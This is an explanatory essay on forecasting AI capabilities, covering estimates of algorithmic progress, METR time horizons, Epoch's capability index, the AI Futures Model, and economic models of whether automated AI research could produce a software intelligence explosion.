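But the result depends heavily on the slope of 0.168, which comes from just three families of Meta's Llama models. With Llama 2 alone the estimate is fourfold a year, and with Llama 3.1 alone it is twentyfold. Compute appears to increase capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, which leaves more of the improvement to attribute to algorithms. The full range is from no progress to fiftyfold.

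Ho's best guess in the February 2026 article is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. So the estimate went from threefold to sixfold to tenfold in about two years. The later figures count more kinds of improvement, particularly gains after pretraining, so the increase doesn't show that progress itself sped up. The estimates are also not independent, because Ho was the lead author each time.

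The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025. They instead measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls once some company has built it. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, the author found the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, then drew a line through the results. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average, but individual lines ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that later models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. He agreed that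 threefold was too low for catching up.

Catching up is easier than leading because a company can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. A company building the most capable model has no stronger model to copy. The 60-fold figure is therefore relevant to forecasting how soon many groups could build a dangerous system after the first group does, but not to forecasting when the first group will build one.

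### Gains that depend on scale

Even the estimates for leading models may not reflect a steady supply of new ideas. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek's methods should be a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two designs don't look that different. He thinks much of the improvement came from better data. Some may also have come from a few inventions that save more compute in larger training runs.

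Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation. They took a small modern language model and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time, to see how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. These included the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so combining the savings from individual papers can exaggerate progress.

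The researchers then trained larger versions of both types of network, and the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Extrapolated to the amounts of compute used in 2023, the results imply a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to an early form of transformer. A better balance between model size and quantity of data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year, and most of it comes from two changes whose full benefit appears only in large training runs. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results have to hold for training runs about 100,000 times larger than any the researchers carried out.

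If they do hold, the measured rate of progress depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models that all use the same improved transformer. The models' efficiency seems to grow by 63 per cent a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but when they are compared with ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so there is no growth.

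Increases in scale inflate measured algorithmic gains less when the comparison is between one year and the next. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the second model. The measured gain is 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, the company uses its new methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations, and finds that the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it. The gain is then 2.5 times, which is still large. Davidson guesses that companies compare their models in roughly this way, so their internal figures may be only slightly inflated, but they haven't published the data needed to check.

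### When compute is not the main driver

The table shows how long growth of five orders of magnitude would take at several of these rates, starting from Aschenbrenner's figure of half an order of magnitude a year for training compute.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves | Compute growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 6.1 years | 8.7 years | 15.5 years |
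| 3 times | 5.1 years | 6.9 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 4.0 years | 5.0 years |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, they provide two-thirds of the growth in effective compute even while compute keeps growing. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share of overall AI progress at perhaps 60 or 80 per cent. If that is right, the best evidence in an argument that presents compute as the driver supports only the smaller part of the forecast. Records of chip purchases are fairly reliable, but most of the predicted growth then comes from algorithmic improvement, a factor that researchers know only to within a range of about 2 to 50. Someone who rejects the argument because training runs have stopped growing also overlooks algorithms, which may still be raising effective compute quickly.

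The table also treats compute and algorithms as independent, which they may not be. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute also produces better algorithms, and derives that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute. If effective compute behaves the same way, halving compute growth would mean that the progress Aschenbrenner projects over five years takes ten, and with no compute growth there would be no progress. The model assumes that AI can't keep improving its own software without more compute, so it isn't evidence against that possibility.

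One reason for such a link is that experiments need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress depends on experiment compute raised to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling experiment compute with the same amount of research labour speeds up software progress by 37 per cent. A company could therefore keep its final training runs the same size and still depend on buying more chips. Anyone who argues that compute is the driver has to specify whether they mean training compute or research compute, because training runs well below Aschenbrenner's trend are evidence against rapid growth in the first but not against rapid growth in the second.

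## Turning a capability trend into a date for automated AI research

Nobody knows how much effective compute automating a researcher's job would take, so forecasters usually extrapolate a measure of what models can do. They have to choose the measure, the curve it will follow, and the level that counts as automation. The measure gets most of the public attention, but the choice of curve or level can also change the forecast date by years.

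### Epoch's capability index

A single benchmark is little use for a long forecast, because models soon score close to 100 per cent on it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. As Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains, Epoch assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an equation:

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

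C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With α_b = 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88 per cent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent. Epoch estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the scores of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks. It can then compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

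Epoch AI's capability index has an arbitrary scale, set by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch finds that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, while models without reasoning gained 6. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, so if the leading models keep gaining 14 points a year, the top score will reach about 190 in June 2028. The trend is fairly straight, but nobody knows what score a model would need to do an AI researcher's job, or whether 190 would be enough.

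### METR's time horizons

Time horizons are popular with forecasters partly because their unit, hours of human work, suggests where that point might be. METR uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks it has no valid timings and uses an expert's value instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

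ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the t at which p = 0.5, which is 2^(α/β). The 80 per cent horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.6, that factor is about five, so a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50 per cent has a two-hour horizon at 80 per cent.

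Two numbers fix the whole curve, so the 80 per cent horizon is not separate evidence. METR (2026) notes the odd consequence that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80 per cent horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which agents usually finish much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average over such tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

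The human times also come from newcomers, such as contractors who have never seen the project. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers did tasks from METR's codebase about ten times faster than the people METR hired to be timed. If a forecaster's threshold is in hours of work by people who know the project, a 12-hour horizon counts as only about 1.2 hours at that ratio. Reaching the threshold then takes 3.3 more doublings, which adds 13 months if horizons double every four months.

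### From twelve hours to a working year

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success. Suppose a model counts as an automated researcher once it can do tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. Reaching that horizon would take log₂(2,000/12), or about 7.4, doublings. At the recent pace of four months per doubling, that would take 30 months, until mid-2028. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to early 2025. At that pace, it would take 52 months, until mid-2030.

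A company that wanted to leave its research to AI would probably require a success rate above 50 per cent. At 80 per cent success, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about an hour. If the threshold is three working years, or 6,000 hours, the horizon has to double 12.6 more times, which would take 50 months at the faster pace and 88 at the slower.

METR published newer measurements in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If this means 40 hours at 50 per cent success, a working year is 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would reach a working year 20 months after November, again in mid-2028.

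| Starting horizon | Threshold | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% (February 2026) | One working month | 3.8 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 12 hours at 50% (February 2026) | One working year | 7.4 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 1 hour at 80% (February 2026) | One working year | 11.0 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| 1 hour at 80% (February 2026) | Three working years | 12.6 | Spring 2030 | Mid-2033 |
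| 40 hours at 50% (November 2026) | One working year | 5.6 | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |

The first four rows use the same model's results. Two people could accept all of METR's measurements of Opus 4.6 and still disagree by six years about the date.

Errors in the measurements matter less than this. Cotra reports a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, but at four months per doubling, that range only changes the 30 months to between 20 and 34. In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons. The fix cut some of them by 20 per cent, equivalent to about five weeks of progress. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five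 months of progress, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

A different set of tasks gives a similar date, because a longer starting horizon makes up for slower growth. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours and the doubling time is 4.8 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year in 27 months.

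### The AI Futures Model

These sums assume that horizons double at a steady rate on the calendar. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, instead simulates the research that produces the growth. Its milestone is the automated coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simulation works roughly like this:

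1. The forecaster projects a company's training compute, experiment compute and human workforce.
2. The model combines human coders, AI coders and experiment compute into an amount of research effort. Extra coders help less and less if experiment compute doesn't grow with them.
3. Research effort improves algorithms, and each improvement takes more effort than the one before.
4. Better algorithms and more training compute together raise effective compute.
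5. Higher effective compute lets AI do more of the coding, which adds to the research effort in step 2.
6. The automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level.

The original version derived the required level from time horizons. The forecaster enters the current horizon, the current doubling time, the horizon an automated coder would need, and whether later doublings will be easier than earlier ones. The model converts these into effective compute. For example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year and horizons double every four months, each doubling requires a third of an order of magnitude more effective compute, and eleven doublings require about 3.7 orders of magnitude. If growth in effective compute later halves, the remaining doublings take twice as long, which extrapolating horizons by calendar time would not account for. Because the inputs are uncertain,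 the forecaster gives ranges, and the model runs many times to produce a spread of dates.

The horizon an automated coder would need is mostly a matter of judgment. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of this horizon, at 80 per cent success, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while his colleague Eli Lifland chose 4.5. METR's new data supported the faster doubling time, but no measurement showed that a one-year horizon was enough. In the simple calculation from a one-hour horizon, Kokotajlo's two changes reduce the wait from 69 months to 44. Even with the faster doubling time, the lower threshold accounts for six of those 25 months.

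Automated AI research requires research taste as well as coding ability, so getting its date from the date of an automated coder also requires an estimate of how much longer AI will take to develop research taste.

### Replacing hours with uplift or revenue

By August 2026, the model's developers had lost some confidence in time horizons as the anchor. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also write that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different dates. They therefore added two anchors, coding uplift and revenue.

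Coding uplift is how many times faster a company's software engineers work with AI than without it. The model's developers prefer this measure because the threshold follows more directly from the milestone. If a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI, the AI must be adding a great deal, and the model's median estimate is a 32-fold speed-up. Lifland and colleagues think the true figure is somewhat lower, because AI can make up for doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people do. They expect uplift to accelerate, as they do time horizons, but they think their dates depend much less on acceleration when they use uplift.

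They also offer a version that fits on one line. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity they extrapolate is uplift minus one:

months to automated coder = d × log₂((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians in August were 2 for current uplift (U_now), 20 for the uplift of an automated coder (U_target) and five months for the doubling time (d). These give 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. Raising the target to 32 adds less than four months.

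Nobody has measured current uplift well, which is the main weakness of this method. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study whose participants probably gained less than most engineers would. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4, though they may well have overestimated. With the other inputs unchanged, 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030 and 4 gives one in autumn 2027. Using uplift instead of horizons therefore makes the threshold clearer, but gives up a well-measured starting point for a vague one. That is probably an improvement for this purpose, because companies can measure uplift better if they try, whereas nobody can run an experiment today to find the horizon of an automated coder.

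The revenue anchor uses sales as the trend. Its starting point is much easier to measure. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, had been growing about tenfold a year when it passed $10 billion. But a forecaster still has to estimate how much a company would earn by the time it had an automated coder. If growth stayed at tenfold a year, choosing $1 trillion rather than $100 billion would delay the forecast date by only one year. Sales can also rise because customers adopt old capabilities, so they may be weak evidence of new ones.

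Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that all three anchors gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and used the same simulation to project effective compute each time. The three forecasters' median dates still differed by more than two years. All their forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

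### Curves that reach infinity

An earlier dispute over *AI 2027* concerned the same acceleration that Lifland and colleagues worry about. In one of the curves behind that scenario, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected in 2025 that such a curve produces an early date almost regardless of the data.

The arithmetic supports the objection. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only 4/0.1 = 40 months in total. The curve reaches a working year in about 22 months if it starts from 12 hours, and in about 35 months if it starts from 12 seconds. A starting value 3,600 times lower therefore delays the date by 13 months, whereas with a steady four-month doubling time it would delay it by 47.

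Kokotajlo and Lifland base their case for acceleration on two arguments rather than on the shape of the graph. First, an AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. A steady exponential never becomes infinite, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must grow faster than that at some point beforehand. Second, they think that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. These arguments give good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but they don't show that it has begun or that 10 per cent is the right amount.

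The data so far don't show it either. When METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a reader pointed out that *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve put the 80 per cent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was then 25 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached only about an hour the following February, so that particular curve was too fast. A forecast that uses an accelerating curve should also give the date without acceleration, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on that assumption.

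### Whether the units are equal

Lewis objects to the measures themselves. He argues that claims about AI speeding up or slowing down need a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. METR's data fit two readings of that 426-minute gain equally well. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the gain exceeds all previous progress in AI. If capability follows the logarithm of the horizon, the gain is 1.3 doublings, one step in a long series.

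Epoch's index has the same problem. The distance between a model that scores 27 per cent and one that scores 88 depends on the logistic curve Epoch assumes, and Lewis notes that a different curve fits the benchmark data about as well. Nguyen and Fithian found that among METR's tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

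A date forecast doesn't require equal units, because relabelling the axis doesn't change the day on which a model first completes year-long tasks. But a forecaster who extends a straight line to find that day still has to choose a scale, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Lewis's argument implies that there is no general reason to expect a trend to stay straight beyond the data.

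He also questions the 2024 acceleration, which appears on both scales and is the main reason to use four months instead of seven. At about that time, developers released the first reasoning models and evaluators introduced many more tests of reasoning. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the longer ones may distinguish more sharply between good models and slightly better ones. Steady progress would then look like a sudden speed-up once models reached the longer tasks. Lewis says his evidence for this is far from conclusive. Even if he is right, four months may be the better rate to extrapolate, because the thresholds also lie among long tasks. But we could no longer conclude from the acceleration that AI research itself had sped up in 2024.

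He prefers concrete indicators and considers economic ones the least bad. The August change to uplift and revenue partly meets this preference, since both are measured in units that have meaning outside a benchmark.

### When the tests run out of difficulty

Opus 4.6 had already solved most of METR's tasks, and the few it had not solved had a large effect on its score. According to Lewis, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed would, strangely, lower its estimated horizon by about 25 per cent, because the fitted curve would become steeper. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, but by May it was warning that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title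 as "getting harder to measure".

METR's update added longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continued on tasks a computer can check, but models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured only on checkable tasks may therefore overstate how close models are to doing a researcher's whole job.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold reduction sets the trend back about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than the extrapolations.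 One reply he discusses is that some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests in a workplace were impossible, even a perfect AI would fail to reach 80 per cent, so part of the difference may not reflect ability.

Longer tests can't fully solve the problem, because a horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. Timing people on year-long tasks would take a year per attempt, and with horizons doubling every four months, they would grow eightfold before the first results came in. For the task lengths that matter most to the forecast, METR will have to rely on estimates of how long people would take.

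## Modelling what happens when AI does the AI research

In the argument, automated AI researchers lead to superintelligence through a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI algorithms and the improved AI then does more of that research. The loop can run on chips a company already owns, so it doesn't depend on new chip factories. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find, so the loop may speed up or slow to a stop.

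*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson call this runaway case a software intelligence explosion.

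### When the loop accelerates

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. A capability improvement also counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the speed of the loop follows in a few steps:

1. Efficiency grows in proportion to cumulative effort raised to the power r.
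2. To double efficiency, cumulative effort therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
3. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
4. The AI workforce is twice as large during each doubling as during the one before.
5. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before.

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 they get shorter, and below 1 they get longer.

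Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about two months and all ten take about 38 months. At r = 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes more than seven years and all ten take about 27 years.

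| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 years |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 2.4 years |

Small errors in r matter more when the loop has to run through more doublings. Ten doublings take about twice as long at an r of 0.9 as at 1.1, but twenty take about four times as long (23 years rather than six).

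The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers do research twice as fast. In practice they would duplicate each other's work and wait for experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) allows for this with a second parameter, p. It is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles overnight. The factor becomes 2^(p(1−r)/r). Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but a low p makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual. At the paper's median of p = 0.3, with r = 1.2 the ten doublings take 52 months instead of 38, and with r = 0.7 they take under eight years instead of 27. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on the losses from working in parallel, which are one of the two things that determine p.

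### Estimating r

We can estimate r before AI research is automated, because it is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and there are historical data on both. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Eth and Davidson report its central estimate as 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They also give Epoch AI's estimates for less relevant kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing AI, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

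Their own best guess for AI software is 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing. They estimate a 30 to 60 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware if people don't intervene.

Davidson and Houlden start from the same 1.4 and show how they adjust it.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
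| Count the value of smarter models as well as cheaper ones | 2.8 |
| Count gains made after pretraining | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| No larger hardware for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
| The easier improvements run out as 2030 approaches | 1.2 |

The adjustments nearly triple the measured figure and then divide it by more than three. Several of them are guesses, and changing any one could reverse the conclusion. Without the adjustment for gains after pretraining, for example, the estimate of r is about 0.8. In their simulations, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with about a 60 per cent chance that it is above 1. Under the simple formula, ten doublings take 15 months if r is 3.6 and about 9,000 years if it is 0.4.

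Uncertainty about past algorithmic progress also makes r uncertain. If threefold progress a year implies an r of 0.7, tenfold progress a year from the same research effort implies an r of about 1.5. Published estimates include both rates, so a forecaster can defend either value of r.

### From the 2023 model to the later ones

How much happens in the first year also depends on how fast research is going when the loop starts. Tom Davidson modelled the run-up to that point in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He began with Cotra's biological anchors and added a fuller account of how AI would speed up its own development. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

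His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. In a simulation where AI gave no help, crossing that gap took about 12 years. When AI took over more and more of the work on software, chips and everything else, it took about five years. Across the full range of inputs, the median was three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 per cent chance of more than 12.5 years.

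Davidson then expected superintelligence within another year, mainly because automated researchers would multiply research effort more than tenfold. He didn't focus on that last stage in 2023. The two 2025 papers examine it by holding hardware fixed and modelling only improvements in software.

Davidson and Houlden start from AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much labour, but they estimate that software would improve only about eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32, because experiments don't speed up as much. They assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, so the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. Because of this fast start, r matters less in the first year than the simple formula suggests. Even if r stays at 0.7, with p at 0.3, software doubles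 about 15 times that year, compared with four times a year recently.

In their simulation, r also falls steadily to zero as software approaches a limit. They place that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first automated researchers, but admit that this range involves a lot of guesswork. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from then on. They find roughly a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would compress three years of recent AI progress (about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT) into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that they would compress ten years' worth into one. By their rough calculation, the takeoff in *AI 2027* is faster than about 80 per cent of their simulations.

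The model relies on another guess to convert software progress into intelligence. Davidson and Houlden use one by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to suggest what six years of progress might produce. A company would go from 30,000 expert-level AI researchers to 30 million, each thinking four times faster than before. Each would be ahead of the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

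Other forecasters were less confident. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports on an August 2025 pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general questions. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Assuming that AI outperformed people on open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 60 per cent, which assumes full automation and sets no deadline. But they suggest that many forecasters wouldn't treat success on month-long projects as the start of an explosion.

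### Whether labour can replace experiments

The strongest reason to doubt the feedback loop is that research also needs compute to run experiments. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set this out with a standard production function from economics:

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

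F(K, L) = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Ȧ is the rate at which the quality of algorithms, A, improves. K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ sets the weight of compute relative to labour. θ is a constant, λ allows for losses when many researchers work in parallel, and φ is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve. The crucial parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs uses about σ per cent more compute per researcher.

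There are three cases when compute is fixed and AI does the research:

- **σ above 1:** enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. The loop explodes if φ + λ is above 1, which is the same as r being above 1 if r = λ/(1−φ).
- **σ equal to 1:** more labour always helps, but it counts for less. The loop explodes if φ + (1−γ)λ is above 1.
- **σ below 1:** compute puts a ceiling on research effort. The loop explodes only if φ is above 1, in which case a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

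Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1, as does Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra also gives labour and experiments roughly equal weight. Under these assumptions, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes about four times as much labour, and tripling it takes about nine times as much.

When σ is below 1, the ceiling can be very low. If labour and compute have equal weight, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This limit is about 5 if σ is 0.7, 32 if it is 0.83 and about 1,000 if it is 0.91. A small change in σ can therefore make the difference between a brief acceleration and one that could continue for a long time.

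To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute use per employee rose even more steeply. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

They then changed one assumption. If larger models need larger experiments, the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the leading models, and those experiments have become more expensive. With that change, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the loop can take off, depending on this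 assumption.

Neither estimate is solid. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, the 2.58 falls to 0.89, which is just below the threshold of 1 and too close to it to tell which side the true value is on. The −0.10 estimate has a deeper problem, because they had no record of each company's research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fit, so a close fit is almost guaranteed. They warn that the −0.10 estimate could be badly wrong.

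### Replies to the bottleneck objection

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) replies to this objection. The σ of 0.7 that sceptics often cite comes from American manufacturing. Davidson points out that such estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And AI researchers can test an idea on a much smaller model, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

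He adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the leading models matter. But Davidson notes that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, and algorithms still kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ near zero but much weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because companies were also hiring many more researchers, who could have made up for some of the shortage.

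Some evidence supports relying on small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest past gains grew with scale, researchers who tested the ideas behind those gains only on small models might have undervalued them.

Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute wouldn't hold the loop back much until late. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. This rests mainly on his judgment, and on conversations with AI researchers, about what abundant labour could do. Whitfill suggests in a forum discussion that σ could change along the way. If it started above 1 and later fell below it, an explosion would begin and then fizzle out.

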